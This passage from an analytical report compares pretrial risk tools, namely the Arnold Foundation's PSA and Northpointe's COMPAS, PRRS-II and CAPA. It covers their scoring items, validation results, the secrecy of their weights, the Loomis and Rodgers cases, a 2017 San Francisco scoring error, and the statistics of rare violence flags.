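California's Senate Bill 10, passed in 2018, would have overhauled bail and set rules for risk tools. An early version barred the tools from using interviews, employment, education, housing or any arrest that hadn't led to a conviction. San Diego County wanted a replacement for the PRRS-II that complied, so Northpointe used the Kent County data again to build the CAPA within those limits. Northpointe also left out age. Voters repealed the bill in November 2020, but by then a second law, Senate Bill 36, had set similar requirements.

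Northpointe says these rules closely match the PSA's design and that the two tools therefore share several factors. Like the PSA, the CAPA uses plain points, without a constant or decimal weights.

| CAPA item | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Pending charges or holds | 1 or more | 2 |
| Top current charge is a felony property or fraud offence | Yes | 2 |
| Jail sentences of 30 days or more | 3 or more | 1 |
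| Missed hearings in past two years | 1 | 1 |
| | 2 or more | 2 |
| History of drug abuse | Yes | 2 |
| On probation or parole at time of offence | Yes | 1 |
| Prior convictions | 1 or more | 1 |
| **Maximum** | | **11** |

A score of 0 is low risk, 1 to 5 is medium and 6 or more is high.

If the 22-year-old scored earlier on the PSA has no drug history and wasn't on probation, the CAPA gives them 2 points for the pending charge, 1 for last year's missed hearing and 1 for the misdemeanour conviction. Their total is 4 (medium risk) if they are charged with misdemeanour theft and 6 (high risk) if they are charged with felony theft, while their PSA scores are the same for both charges. A 50-year-old with the same record would get the same CAPA total but a lower new-arrest score from the PSA.

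The property item adds 2 points for a burglary charge but none for a murder charge. Northpointe had considered giving points for any felony charge, but narrowed the item to felony theft and fraud because it expected nearly everyone assessed in San Diego to face a felony under Senate Bill 10. The bill never took effect, and about two-thirds of the people assessed had a misdemeanour as their top charge. The narrower item still predicts failure reasonably well. In San Diego, 38 per cent of released people with a felony property charge missed court or had a new arrest, compared with 23 per cent of other released people.

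The drug item requires more judgment than the others. Staff check the criminal record for drug charges or treatment and decide whether they show a history of drug abuse. A yes counts as much as a pending charge. A drug charge that prosecutors later dropped could apparently contribute to a yes, which seems hard to reconcile with the early bill's ban on counting arrests that did not lead to a conviction.

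### The San Diego validation

Northpointe also ran the study of the CAPA for the sheriff's department, which supplied the outcome data. Staff assessed people booked into the county's jails between September and December 2018. After exclusions, the researchers followed 3,953 released people until the end of June 2019. Judges weren't using the CAPA for release decisions at the time, so the scores hadn't influenced who got out.

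The AUC was 0.699 for new arrests (95 per cent confidence interval 0.675 to 0.724) and 0.643 for missed court dates (0.617 to 0.669). The tool was better at ranking women by their risk of missing court than men, with an AUC of 0.700 against 0.621. The next table shows the outcomes at each risk level. Northpointe reported results for the low and high levels, and the medium rates come from subtracting those from its totals.

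| Level | Share of people | New arrest | Missed court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0) | 42% | 5% | 8% |
| Medium (1–5) | 50% | 15% | 15% |
| High (6–11) | 8% | 29% | 27% |

The low level is informative, but the line between medium and high is less so. Northpointe's figures imply that about 28 per cent of people with exactly 5 points had a new arrest, almost the same as in the high group. The gap was larger for missed court dates, at roughly 21 per cent for people with 5 points and 27 per cent for the high group. Only 19 per cent of the people who had a new arrest were in the high group, because the tool rated far more people low or medium.

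When the study ended, 46 per cent of the people in it had an open case and had not failed. Some of them will have failed later, so the true failure rates up to the end of the case are higher than those in the table.

The other is that Northpointe changed the CAPA after collecting the San Diego results and then tested the changed version on the same people, so this wasn't a clean test on new data. It also chose the cut-offs in that sample. One change, counting missed hearings only from the past two years instead of from any time, looks well supported. About half of the people with a recent missed hearing failed again in some way, compared with 39 per cent of those who had ever missed one.

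Another change had much weaker support. The trial version had an item for people convicted of a crime committed on pretrial release. Northpointe dropped it because black defendants with an arrest on bail failed slightly less often than other black defendants, and concluded that the item would wrongly raise black defendants' scores. Only five black defendants in the sample had such an arrest, and one of the five failed. One more failure among them would have reversed the comparison. Among white defendants, 16 of the 18 with an arrest on bail failed.

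These AUCs can't show whether the CAPA is better than the PSA. Judges, police and court records all affect an AUC, and San Diego's differ from those in places that have tested the PSA. A proper comparison would score the same people with both tools.

### Which of these tools is in use

In 2019 two California counties were using the PRRS-II, and the company planned to replace it with the CAPA in its software for the state. San Diego County has since adopted the CAPA. Under the county probation department's procedure *Pretrial Services (Adult)* (2023), the sheriff's department runs the revised version, the CAPA-R, after each arrest and booking, then reports to the court whether it recommends supervised release and how closely staff should monitor the person. The San Diego County Sheriff says on a web page that the CAPA-R complies with the state's rules and that staff are finalising its implementation.

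The company told Stanford Law School that its contracts prohibit it from naming the agencies that use its tools. Nobody outside the company can therefore count the courts that use the PRRS-II or check whether a given court has set its own deciles, as Northpointe advised.

### Who can see the weights

Anyone can recalculate a PSA score from the published points. For the PRRS-II, Northpointe has published the eight items and the form of the equation, but with letters in place of the numerical weights. A defendant can therefore check that a report lists the right number of missed hearings, but can't work out whether being unemployed raised their score by one decile or three.

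In May 2019, when asked about public access, the company said the weights were not available. In Stanford Law School's factsheet the next month, the company said licensed users and "stakeholders" could have them. It also named defendants and attorneys among the stakeholders who would be able to see how the CAPA works, so a defence lawyer might have a claim to the PRRS-II weights too, though a journalist or an independent researcher apparently wouldn't.

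The company does not share COMPAS's weights, but the PRRS-II's factors are public, and so is the 40-page San Diego study with its full table of CAPA points. Critics sometimes overstate the secrecy. *Pretrial Assessments* (2024), from the pretrial agencies' association NAPSA, recommends transparent, not-for-profit tools. It quotes researchers who tested the PSA in Kentucky and wrote that the company refuses to share COMPAS's factors, weights, scaling and detailed validations.

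California law is part of the reason for that openness. Senate Bill 36 requires agencies to publish each item in a pretrial tool, how staff score it and how much it counts. The rule applies to both free and commercial tools, and Santa Cruz County publishes information about the PSA to comply with it. So in California the PSA no longer has an advantage in openness over Northpointe's tool. Northpointe chose secrecy for commercial reasons. The statistics didn't require it, because the CAPA assesses much the same factors as the PRRS-II using points that a clerk could add up by hand.

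### *Loomis*: a secret score at sentencing

A Wisconsin case tested whether a court may use a score whose formula the defendant can't see. The state accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and operating a vehicle without the owner's consent. His presentence report included high COMPAS scores for pretrial risk, general recidivism and violent recidivism. The prosecutor cited all three, including the pretrial score, although the case was past the pretrial stage. The judge mentioned the COMPAS assessment when ruling out probation, and Loomis appealed.

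In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that the score violated his right to due process, partly because he couldn't check its accuracy without knowing the weights. Justice Bradley, writing for the state supreme court, replied that Loomis had the same report as the judge, with the scores and a list of 21 questions and answers about his record. Loomis could, Bradley wrote, correct any wrong answers and argue that other facts showed the scores were mistaken.

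This lets a defendant catch errors in the record but not in the formula. If the formula gives far too much weight to old arrests, a defendant can verify every arrest and still not find the problem. Bradley conceded that the scores don't show how the program uses the information. She chose to warn judges rather than require Northpointe to disclose the weights.

The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores, but not to use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The scores also can't be the deciding factor in whether someone can be supervised safely in the community, and judges must give reasons for the sentence other than the scores. Every presentence report with COMPAS scores must carry written warnings that Northpointe keeps the weights secret and didn't develop the tool for sentencing, that the scores describe groups and not individuals, that some studies have raised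 concerns about minority defendants, and that nobody had yet validated the tool in Wisconsin.

Loomis also objected to the use of sex, but the two sides couldn't agree on how COMPAS used it because the formula was secret. Northpointe's 2012 guide contains part of the answer. The default setting at that time ranked women against women and men against men, so a man and a woman with the same raw score could get different deciles. Bradley accepted the use of sex on the ground that it makes predictions more accurate. The PSA doesn't use sex as a factor.

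The company announced the ruling under the title *Wisconsin vs. Loomis: Court Affirms the Use of COMPAS in Sentencing*, though it quoted the condition about limits and cautions. The decision is narrower than that title. Loomis challenged the use of COMPAS only at sentencing, so the court had no reason to rule on bail hearings. He made no equal protection claim about sex, and the court declined to judge whether the research on COMPAS was sound. The trial judge also said he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores, so the court never had to consider someone whose sentence had changed because of a formula they couldn't inspect.

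Two justices wrote separate opinions. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the court had repeatedly asked the lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers. Her colleagues had refused Northpointe's offer to file a brief explaining it, although she thought the court "needed all the help it could get."

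### *Rodgers*: suing over the PSA

The main case on the PSA was instead about whether its developer, the Laura and John Arnold Foundation, is liable when a released person kills someone. June Rodgers's son was murdered, allegedly by a man whom a New Jersey court had released days earlier. She sued the foundation under the state's product liability law, which holds makers and sellers strictly liable for certain defective products, meaning that the injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness.

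A federal trial court dismissed the claim. Judge Krause (2020), writing for a three-judge appeals panel in *June Rodgers v. Christopher Christie*, upheld the dismissal because the PSA isn't a "product" under that law. She reasoned that the foundation doesn't distribute the PSA commercially, which Rodgers hadn't contested on appeal, and that the PSA is a formula, not a physical object or anything like one. The law doesn't treat information and recommendations as products, and holding people strictly liable for spreading ideas would raise free speech problems.

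The panel didn't decide whether the PSA had scored the man correctly, whether the tool was defective, or whether it had helped to cause the death. The trial court had ruled that Rodgers hadn't plausibly shown causation, but Krause found no need to review that ruling. The opinion isn't binding precedent, and it rests on a prediction of how New Jersey's supreme court would read the law. It would apply only in part to COMPAS, because Northpointe sells its tools under licence and so couldn't use the panel's first reason. Northpointe could still argue that a formula isn't a product.

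## Using court records instead of an interview

The appeals panel in *Rodgers* never examined whether staff had scored the released man correctly. That would have required checking nine facts against official records, the only source the PSA accepts.

The "no interview" rule applies only to scoring. Staff may still talk to the person, and APPR's scoring manual assumes that some do. They can pass an explanation, such as a hospital stay, on to the judge, but it can't change the score. A court can also ask where someone lives or whether they are in treatment, and use the answers when it sets release conditions.

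### The argument for leaving answers out

The case for a records-only score rests on three claims:

1. Once a formula has the person's record, interview answers add little to the prediction.
2. Interviews take staff time and miss people who refuse to answer or can't.
3. Records are more reliable than what people say about themselves.

Even a short interview is a waste of time if the answers don't make the predictions more accurate. If they do, a court has to weigh the accuracy it loses by skipping the interview against the time it saves.

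### Do answers add anything to the record?

A fact about a defendant can predict missed court dates by itself but add little to what the court record already shows. Suppose, using invented figures, that half of unemployed defendants have missed a hearing before, compared with a fifth of employed defendants. Among those who have missed one, 35 per cent of the unemployed and 33 per cent of the employed fail to appear again. Among those who haven't, the rates are 16 and 14 per cent. Overall, about 26 per cent of unemployed defendants and 18 per cent of employed defendants miss court, a gap of about 8 points. Between defendants with the same record, the gap is only 2 points, so asking about employment barely improves the prediction.

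The PSA's developers reported finding this kind of redundancy, and they looked for it the right way, by testing facts together. But the published evidence is limited. *Criminal Justice Data Used to Develop the Public Safety Assessment* describes the method but gives no accuracy figures comparing a formula that includes interview facts with one that doesn't.

Pooling data from different agencies may also have put interview facts at a disadvantage. A felony conviction means much the same thing in Kentucky and Connecticut, but employment may not if one agency records full-time and part-time work separately and another records only yes or no. A fact that agencies measure inconsistently will look like a weak predictor in pooled data even if it predicts well locally. Virginia supplied one of the nine datasets, and a modified version of Virginia's own tool includes three interview questions, so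 its designers evidently thought some answers were useful.

An average can also hide the people for whom interview answers would help most. In *Evidence to Move Forward*, Lovins and Magnuson (2026) studied 7,077 people in Multnomah County, Oregon, who had PSA scores and closed cases. About two in five had an FTA total of zero, meaning no pending charge, no conviction and no missed hearing. Of these, 14.5 per cent missed court. The PSA can't tell which of them will miss court, because none of them has any of the factors counted in that total. Learning which of them had no phone or fixed address might help, but that is an untested guess.

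The most direct challenge comes from King County, Washington, where researchers built the Personal Recognizance Interview and Needs Screen (PRINS). It combines criminal history with facts about work, education, social support and living situation. *Improving Pre-Trial Risk Assessment*, by Ursino, Hamilton and Kigirl, reports a comparison by the tool's designers, using data from a pilot of 28,147 cases in which judges weren't allowed to consider the PRINS results. The designers calculated the scores that the PSA and two other tools, from Ohio and Virginia, would have given, then plotted the estimated probability of failure against each tool's scores.

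The estimated probability of each of the three outcomes rose more steeply with PRINS scores than with the other tools' scores. At the top of the scale, PRINS's estimated probability of a new arrest was 14 percentage points higher than the other tools'. The gap was 12 points for violent arrests and 11 to 15 points for missed court dates.

These results are weaker evidence for using interviews than they seem. The designers fitted PRINS to King County and weighted the items separately for men and women, while the other tools were developed elsewhere, so PRINS would probably have fitted better even without an interview question. The designers also used the pilot cases to update PRINS, so if they compared the updated version, it had the further advantage of being fitted partly to the test cases. The Virginia tool also did worse than PRINS, even though the version Multnomah County used included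 interview questions.

The 12-point gap for violent arrests is a difference between estimated probabilities for people at the top of the scale, though Ursino and colleagues call it an improvement in predictive accuracy. It doesn't show how many people score that high or how often the estimates are right. A better test would remove the interview items from PRINS, refit the remaining weights on the same cases and measure how much worse the predictions got.

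### Staff time and missing people

There is better evidence that using records instead of interviews saves resources. Until 2023, Multnomah County used the modified Virginia tool, and officers based in the jail asked each person its three questions. According to Lovins and Magnuson, research supported that tool's predictions. The county dropped it because the interviews strained resources and limited how many assessments officers could produce for arraignment judges. With the PSA, the county could screen every adult booked into the jail. Staff completed 34,920 assessments between June 2023 and December 2025, or more than 1,100 a month.

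Most of the time spent on an interview presumably goes to getting an officer to the right person before the arraignment, which takes about as long for three questions as for ten. If so, a court saves far more time by eliminating a three-question interview than by shortening a longer one.

Interview-based tools may also miss people who are too drunk to answer or whose lawyers have told them to say nothing. *How well does CJA's pretrial release assessment work?* (Kitzmiller and Gewirtz, 2025) describes one such tool, New York City's eight-factor assessment, which applies in most cases where staff conduct an interview.

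But a tool that uses only records misses some people too. *Triage Score* reports that in the Utah trial of the PSA, the state's software couldn't read some records from other states. It produced no PSA for people with such records, so the trial left them out. The paper describes the missing share as "unknown but not huge". Because all of these people have a record in another state, they aren't a random sample of people arrested, and the trial's results may not apply to them.

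Alaska introduced its own records-only tool in January 2018. *Pretrial risk assessment tool developed for Alaska* (Cravez, 2018) explains that FBI security rules kept out-of-state criminal history out of the scores, so a person with three recent convictions in Washington could be scored as if they had none. In most cases, judges could consider out-of-state convictions if they knew about them. The state planned to collect the missing data and retest the tool.

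The PSA's rules require staff to check out-of-state records, but some entries are unclear. If staff can't tell whether an old charge from another state is still pending, APPR tells them to leave it out of the score. If the charge was pending, the new-arrest total is then 3 points too low. If staff can't tell whether a conviction was for a violent offence, they leave it out of the violence count until they learn more.

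### Errors that raise a score

Other rules raise scores. A warrant for a missed hearing counts even if prosecutors later drop the case or the judge cancels the warrant, unless the judge cancels it the same day. Suppose a defendant misses a hearing because they are in hospital, and the judge cancels the warrant the next morning after seeing proof. If police arrest the defendant again within two years, the missed hearing still adds 2 points to the failure-to-appear score and 1 point to the new-arrest score.

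Records can disagree even about a person's age. In one of the manual's examples, the jail's records list a person as 21, while state or national records list them as 31, with ten years of adult arrests. Staff should use the older age, which lowers the new-arrest total by 2 points.

In all these cases the defendant may know the truth, but they also have a reason to invent a job or deny a conviction. Staff would need to check the answers, which takes more time. So records are probably more reliable on average for the facts the PSA uses, though that doesn't help much if staff misread them.

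### The San Francisco error of 2017

On 11 July 2017, a San Francisco judge released 19-year-old Lamonte Mims, whom police had arrested a week earlier on gun charges. Five days later, Mims and Fantasy Decuir robbed the photographer Edward French at the Twin Peaks viewpoint, and Decuir shot him dead. A judge sentenced both to life without parole for murder, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Fantasy Decuir and Lamonte Mims Sentenced to Life*.

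The PSA report that recommended releasing Mims with conditions was wrong. Nancy Rubin, who ran the nonprofit that scored the PSA for the city, said staff had miscounted the days Mims had previously spent in jail, according to KPBS's *Did A Bail Reform Algorithm Contribute To This San Francisco Man's Murder?* (2017). In NBC Bay Area's *Victim's Sister Blames Judge for Releasing Suspect*, a spokesman for the district attorney also confirmed a miscalculation.

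KTVU's *Twin Peaks killing raises questions on computer program that evaluates inmates* reports that Mims had a score of 6 and should have had two more points for a jail term in San Mateo County. That matches the PSA item for a prior sentence to incarceration, which adds 2 points to the new-arrest total. The 6 is almost certainly a raw total, because 6 is the highest possible scaled score. If so, his scaled new-arrest score should have been 5 instead of 4, which would have changed the recommendation under San Francisco's framework from release with conditions to no release.

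ABC7 News reported that Mims himself had answered "no" to the question about an earlier sentence. Relying on his answer would have broken the PSA's rules, and the report doesn't fit the agency's account. Rubin promised to retrain staff on the different ways a jail sentence can appear on a rap sheet, or criminal history printout. ABC7 also reported that Mims had served three months for violating probation. Such a term may be easy to miss if the original entry shows only probation. Under APPR's current manual, it counts if a court revoked the probation and ordered a term of at least 14 days.

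The court probably had the correct information. Rubin told KTVU that the packet given to the court includes the criminal history and rap sheets. According to the transcript, the prosecutor said he had reviewed the PSA and that it seemed to take account of everything in his file. He then asked that Mims report four times a week if released. The score may have led everyone to read the file less carefully, but one hearing isn't enough evidence to tell.

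A correct score would have changed the recommendation, and the judge might well have followed it. But neither score predicted a killing. Even among people in the PSA's development data with the corrected score of 5, fewer than half were arrested again, usually for something much less serious than murder. KPBS's claim that "a miscalculation ended in murder" therefore overstates the effect of the error.

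The case also does not show how common such errors are. Another spokesman for the district attorney told KPBS that staff had got calculations wrong "on many occasions" but gave no number.

The automated scoring that APPR requires wouldn't have prevented this mistake, because a computer adds up whatever answers staff enter. A second reading of the record could have caught it, and APPR's rules also call for continuous quality checks. In Alaska, Cravez reports, a second officer rescored about 6 per cent of assessments each month without knowing they had already been scored. Rescoring a sample is a good way to find out how often staff make errors and which staff need coaching, but it gives little protection in any one case. A random sample of that size would have had about a 1 in 17 chance of including Mims.

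An interview could serve as another check. If staff are talking to the person anyway, they can ask about earlier jail sentences, and recheck the rap sheet if the person reports one but the form shows none. The final answer would still come from the record, so this arguably complies with the PSA's rule.

The San Francisco Superior Court (2026) has since announced that the county's probation department would take over the assessments, mainly because the nonprofit had refused to hand over financial records, not because of its PSA scoring. The court also complained of inaccurate supervision reports, including some that recorded people as failing to check in when they had met every requirement. Those reports aren't used in the PSA, but they are official records that the defendants could have corrected.

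### What an interview can reveal about release conditions

Ursino and colleagues also argue that interviews are useful even if they don't improve prediction, because judges often consider housing, drug use, mental health and employment when they set conditions. Unlike past convictions, these things can change, so supervision can address them. The designers also argue that judges who think a tool omits important facts will override its recommendations more often. Cravez notes that relying on fixed facts also makes it hard for a defendant to show improvement.

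The strongest reason to interview defendants seems to be to learn what would help them get to court. The PSA gives 4 failure-to-appear points to a person who missed two recent hearings because they couldn't afford the bus, and the same number to a person who missed two because they were hiding from the police. A free ride to court would help only the first. Text reminders, the condition with the best evidence, require a working phone number, which often only the defendant can supply.

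Interview answers don't have to count towards the score. A court could score everyone from records and then interview only the people it expects to release with conditions. The main risk is that judges would treat a lost job as a sign of danger instead of a reason to offer help, which raises the problem of using employment and housing as proxies.

Judges often hear such facts anyway. Under Alaska's bail law, they must consider family ties, employment and length of residence alongside the score, and in Dane County the defence lawyer could mention them at the hearing. But in the Utah trial, as *Triage Score* explains, judges made the first release decision from a paper file, without a hearing. Going without an interview matters more in a system like that, because neither the defendant nor a lawyer can mention a job, a hospital stay or a mistake in the record.

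### How much interviewing COMPAS needs

The PSA's advantage over COMPAS depends on which COMPAS tool a court would otherwise use. The advantage is largest over the full questionnaire, but Northpointe didn't design that questionnaire for release decisions, and even Broward County used only part of it before trial.

The PRRS-II requires only two interview items that the PSA does not. Multnomah County's experience suggests that even two questions could be a real burden in a busy jail, and because the formula can't handle a missing answer, a person who won't discuss their job gets no score. The PSA has no such advantage over the CAPA, because Northpointe left both items out of that tool. It did so to comply with California's draft rules, so their absence isn't evidence that the answers were useless.

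## Separate scores for missed court dates, new arrests and violence

The CAPA and the PSA both use only records, but the CAPA gives a judge one number, while the PSA gives two scores and a flag. The argument for splitting the number is that missing court, getting arrested again and hurting somebody have different causes, do different amounts of harm and call for different responses. A judge given a single rating for "pretrial failure" has to guess which of them it refers to.

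### Two people with the same total

Two hypothetical defendants are both booked for trespassing. Person A is 35 and missed two hearings last year, in a case that prosecutors later dropped. Person B is 21 and has one pending charge. Neither has any other record. The rates in this table come from people with the same scores in the PSA's development data.

| | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to appear | 4 points, score 4 | 1 point, score 2 |
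| New arrest | 2 points, score 2 | 5 points, score 4 |
| Sum of points | 6 | 6 |
| Sum of scores | 6 | 6 |
| Missed court | 31% | 15% |
| New arrest | 15% | 30% |
| Violent arrest | 1.3% | 1.3% |

All of A's points come from the missed hearings. B's pending charge adds 1 point to the failure-to-appear score and 3 to the new-arrest score, and being under 23 adds another 2 to the new-arrest score.

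A judge who saw only the 6 would have no reason to treat them differently. The separate scores suggest that A's main problem is getting to court, and text reminders might solve it. B will probably turn up, but three in ten people with B's new-arrest score were arrested again, and text reminders won't prevent that. B also has no violence flag, so a new arrest would probably be for something less serious.

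Combining the outcomes also produces a larger number than either risk alone. If the table's rates hold for A, A's chance of missing court or being arrested again is between 31 per cent (if everyone who gets arrested also misses court) and 46 per cent (if nobody does both). For B, the range is 30 to 45 per cent. The two "failure" rates look almost identical, and a judge might well read either as a measure of danger.

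### Different risks, different powers

In *Disentangling Flight Risk from Dangerousness* (2016), the law professor Lauryn Gouldin argues that the law often requires judges to keep the risks apart. New Jersey's statute, for example, lets judges set money bail only to make sure that a defendant appears, not to protect the public, so A's record could support money bail there but B's couldn't. In most states, defendants lose their bail money if they fail to appear but not if they commit a new crime, so bail gives B no extra reason not to commit one.

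Other conditions also suit one risk better than the other. Surrendering a passport makes it harder to flee, while a curfew or an order to stay away from a victim is meant to prevent harm. A GPS monitor makes it difficult to disappear but can only discourage someone from committing a crime.

Gouldin also expects separate scores to improve judges' thinking. Judges easily remember a released defendant who killed someone, and fear of a repeat can inflate their estimate of the risk that an ordinary defendant will miss court. Having to consider each risk separately might slow their thinking down. This is plausible, but the research she cites is about judges' reasoning in general and didn't test separate bail scores. Her point about feedback is more straightforward. Judges rarely hear how their release decisions turned out unless something went badly wrong, and a court that tracks only "failure"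 can't tell them whether defendants are missing court or committing new crimes.

She praises the PSA for scoring the risks separately, though she notes that the foundation advertised the feature without explaining why it mattered. In the late 1970s, John Goldkamp and Michael Gottfredson had already developed separate formulas for missed court dates, rearrest and serious rearrest in Philadelphia, but they didn't use them in their study of bail guidelines.

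### Scores that rise together

The PSA's scores are not fully independent, because they draw on many of the same facts. Every fact that adds to the failure-to-appear score also adds to the new-arrest score, except a missed hearing from more than two years ago. Pending charges and prior convictions count towards all three results. Two of the outcomes also overlap, since Utah State Courts' *Public Safety Assessment Risk Factor and Outcome Definitions* treats violent arrests as a subset of new arrests.

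As a result, some pairs of scores can't occur. Someone with the lowest failure-to-appear score can't score above 2 for new arrest, and someone with the highest can't score below 4. The grid in Montana Courts' *Montana Pretrial Release Conditions Matrix* (2026) has 36 boxes, and 11 are blank for this reason.

Separate scores still matter for people like A and B because the two scales use different weights. Recent missed hearings can supply 4 of the 7 possible points for failure to appear but only 2 of the 13 for new arrest. For people who score low on both scales or high on both, the second score adds little. The Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research leaflet *Using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)* uses only such people as examples, one with scores of 1 and 2 and the other with 5 and 6.

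### Two scores, one release level

APPR forbids courts to combine the scores, but the matrix turns each pair into a single release level, which can remove much of the separation between the scores.

Montana's matrix does distinguish between A and B. A gets Level 1, which means court reminders and basic conditions such as staying in the state. B gets Level 2, which adds a check-in at least once a month. Level 1 seems about right for A, but Level 2 is more doubtful for B because researchers haven't shown that this kind of monitoring reduces arrests.

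If A had also missed a hearing five years ago, A's failure-to-appear score would rise to 5, the new-arrest score would stay at 2, and the matrix would put A in Level 2 with B. Both would start with the same monthly check-in, even though people with their scores had different outcomes. According to Montana Courts, 47 per cent of people with A's new failure-to-appear score missed court, compared with 10 per cent of people with B's. For new arrests, the rates were 18 per cent for A's score and 38 per cent for B's.

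Utah State Courts' *Pretrial Release Conditions Matrix*, from Davis County, has a similar problem. Courts are supposed to fit conditions to both scores, but everyone in the top two levels gets extra reminders or other help with court attendance, whichever score put them there.

APPR would answer that a level is only a starting point and that the judge can change it after hearing about the person's job, family or housing. But a judge with only a few minutes for each case may rely on the level alone.

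Some evidence also suggests that no single set of levels suits every purpose. *Sensible pretrial reform* (Demichele, Walker and Silver, 2024) used data from three counties to compare the PSA's current matrix with a version that takes the risk of violence into account. The current levels were better at predicting missed court dates, and the revised levels were better at predicting violent arrests. A court that wants one level per person therefore has to make a value judgment about which outcome matters more.

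### A missed hearing is not flight

The PSA counts any missed hearing that led to a warrant, whatever the reason for the absence, unless the person was in custody. It therefore doesn't measure the "flight risk" that judges and lawyers often talk about.

In *Defining Flight Risk*, Gouldin divides people who miss court into three groups: those who flee the jurisdiction, those who stay but keep hiding from the court, and those whose absence was preventable and does little harm. She expects the first group to be small and perhaps shrinking, since technology makes it harder to disappear. The groups differ in intent and in how hard the person is to find, so a higher score for missing court isn't the same as a higher risk of flight.

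Robinson and Koepke's *Civil Rights and Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2019) attributes most missed dates to problems such as late buses, childcare, work or confusion about the schedule. The National Institute of Corrections' *Court Nonappearance and New Case Filings* also describes absences as often unintentional. A's two missed hearings could fit any of Gouldin's groups, and A would get a 4 on the PSA in each case.

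*The Case Against Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020) argues that a tool built to predict flight itself wouldn't be accurate enough to justify restricting anyone's liberty. Its publisher, the Pretrial Justice Institute, used to support risk tools and now opposes them. At a minimum, developers would need records that distinguish people who fled from people who missed court for other reasons, such as oversleeping, and warrants don't show the difference. For now, the failure-to-appear score is a reasonable guide to who needs help getting to court, but it is a poor reason to detain someone as a flight risk.

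The new-arrest score has the same weakness. Under Utah's definitions, a new arrest includes any traffic or criminal charge that could bring a jail sentence, so driving on a suspended licence may count as much as burglary. But the definition of violence leaves out threats and harassment. Robinson and Koepke list intimidation of witnesses and victims among the things communities fear most when someone is released, and the PSA has no separate score for it.

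### Why most violence flags are wrong

Violent arrests before trial are rare. *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (Desmarais, Monahan and Austin, 2021) puts the usual rate at between less than 1 per cent and 3 per cent of released people. Even a useful flag will be wrong about most of the people it marks when the outcome is this rare.

In an invented example, a court releases 1,000 people, and police later arrest 20 of them for violence. A flag marks 100 of the 1,000, including 10 of those 20.

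| | Violent arrest | No violent arrest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 890 | 900 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 10 per cent of flagged people have a violent arrest, but that is about nine times the 1.1 per cent rate among people without the flag. Half of the people who have a violent arrest were not flagged.

When the outcome is rarer, a larger share of the flags are wrong. Suppose only 10 people in the 1,000 have a violent arrest, and the flag still marks half of them and the same share of everyone else as before. It then marks 5 people correctly and about 91 wrongly, so roughly 95 per cent of the flags are wrong. This base rate matches the one in Washington, DC, where 1 per cent of released people have a violent arrest, according to the Pretrial Justice Institute.

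The PSA's real flag does less well than the invented one. *Technical Flaws of Pretrial Risk Assessments Raise Grave Concerns* (Barabas, Benjamin, Bowers and colleagues, 2019), a letter to an Illinois court commission, cites the tool's development data. In those data, 8 per cent of people with a flag had a violent arrest, about four times the 2 per cent rate among people without one. The 8 per cent is an average, and people who only just qualified for a flag had about half that rate.

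Barabas and colleagues add that a tool designed purely for accuracy would predict that nobody will be violent. In the table, that prediction is right for 980 of 1,000 people, while the flag is right for only 900. But accuracy treats a wrong flag and a missed violent arrest as equally bad, and few people would. The flag correctly identifies 10 people who are arrested for violence and wrongly flags 90 others, so it's worthwhile if missing one violent arrest does more than nine times as much harm as wrongly flagging one person.

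The harm from a wrong flag depends on how the court uses it. If the judge only reads the police report more carefully, 90 wrong flags do very little harm, but detaining everyone with a flag would jail 90 people who would not have been arrested for a violent offense.

The letter's other statistical objection is weaker. It is that the uncertainty around any one person's risk of violence is so wide, perhaps 20 to 60 per cent, that nearly everyone's range overlaps and no tool can tell people apart. But by the letter's own figures, the development data covered hundreds of thousands of cases, enough to establish that flagged people as a group had a higher rate of violent arrest.

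### The defence of the flag

Supporters of risk tools mostly don't dispute these numbers. Law360's *Risk Assessment Tools Are Not A Failed 'Minority Report'* replies that the tools estimate relative risk, meaning who is riskier than whom. Desmarais and colleagues argue that the tools predict violent crime much better than chance. They say the proper comparison is with a judge skimming documents for a few minutes, because judges will assess the danger with or without a score.

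Those are good reasons to use a flag when deciding who gets a closer look, but much weaker reasons to detain someone. To decide on detention, a judge needs to know how dangerous the person is, and "four times as likely as other people" can still mean an 8 per cent chance.

The sponsors respond by limiting how courts use the results. Besides keeping detention out of the matrix, APPR's *Responsible Use of the PSA* rules out automatic increases in the release level and even advises against colouring boxes orange or red, which might alarm judges. It also says courts should present scores as chances of success. The wording matters because people can misread risk labels. In a study that Barabas and colleagues cite, people judging sex offenders labelled "moderate-high" risk guessed a reoffending rate more than twice the true one. A violence flag shown without a rate could lead judges to make the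 same mistake, and printing "92 in 100 people with this flag had no violent arrest" beside it would help.

Courts don't always follow the advice. The City of New Orleans matrix, for example, has an automatic increase for a flag. Montana keeps the flag out of its matrix but lets a judge respond to it by requiring money up front. APPR advises against that, and it is the mismatch Gouldin warned about, because paying bail doesn't make a person less dangerous.

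### How COMPAS reports the same risks

Northpointe's tools handle the outcomes in three ways, and only the PRRS-II fully merges them. The PRRS-II's weights are secret, so nobody outside the company and its licensed users can work out whether A or B would score higher.

The CAPA also produces one score, but Northpointe tested that score against missed court dates and new arrests separately. A court can see from the results how often people with a given score miss court or are arrested again, but can't use them to distinguish A from B. A gets 2 CAPA points for the missed hearings, B gets 2 for the pending charge, and both are medium risk. In San Diego, 15 per cent of medium-risk people missed court and 15 per cent had a new arrest, so the judge would see the same figures for both defendants. According to Gouldin, Colorado's tool similarly gives one score with a success rate for each outcome.

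Broward County's COMPAS reports also gave three separate scores, so separate reporting is not unique to the PSA. The reports gave more detail on violence, rating it from 1 to 10, while the PSA shows only a flag. But the county then merged the three scores into one to set supervision. A matrix also produces a single level, but it can put A and B in different levels, as Montana's does, whereas a plain sum would always give them the same result.

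## Leaving out race and the facts that track it

Neither the PSA nor COMPAS takes race as an input. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation counts this among the PSA's strengths, but people who call a risk tool race-neutral may be making any of four claims:

- Race isn't an input.
- Obvious proxies for race aren't inputs either. A proxy is a permitted fact that carries information about a forbidden one, as a home address can about race.
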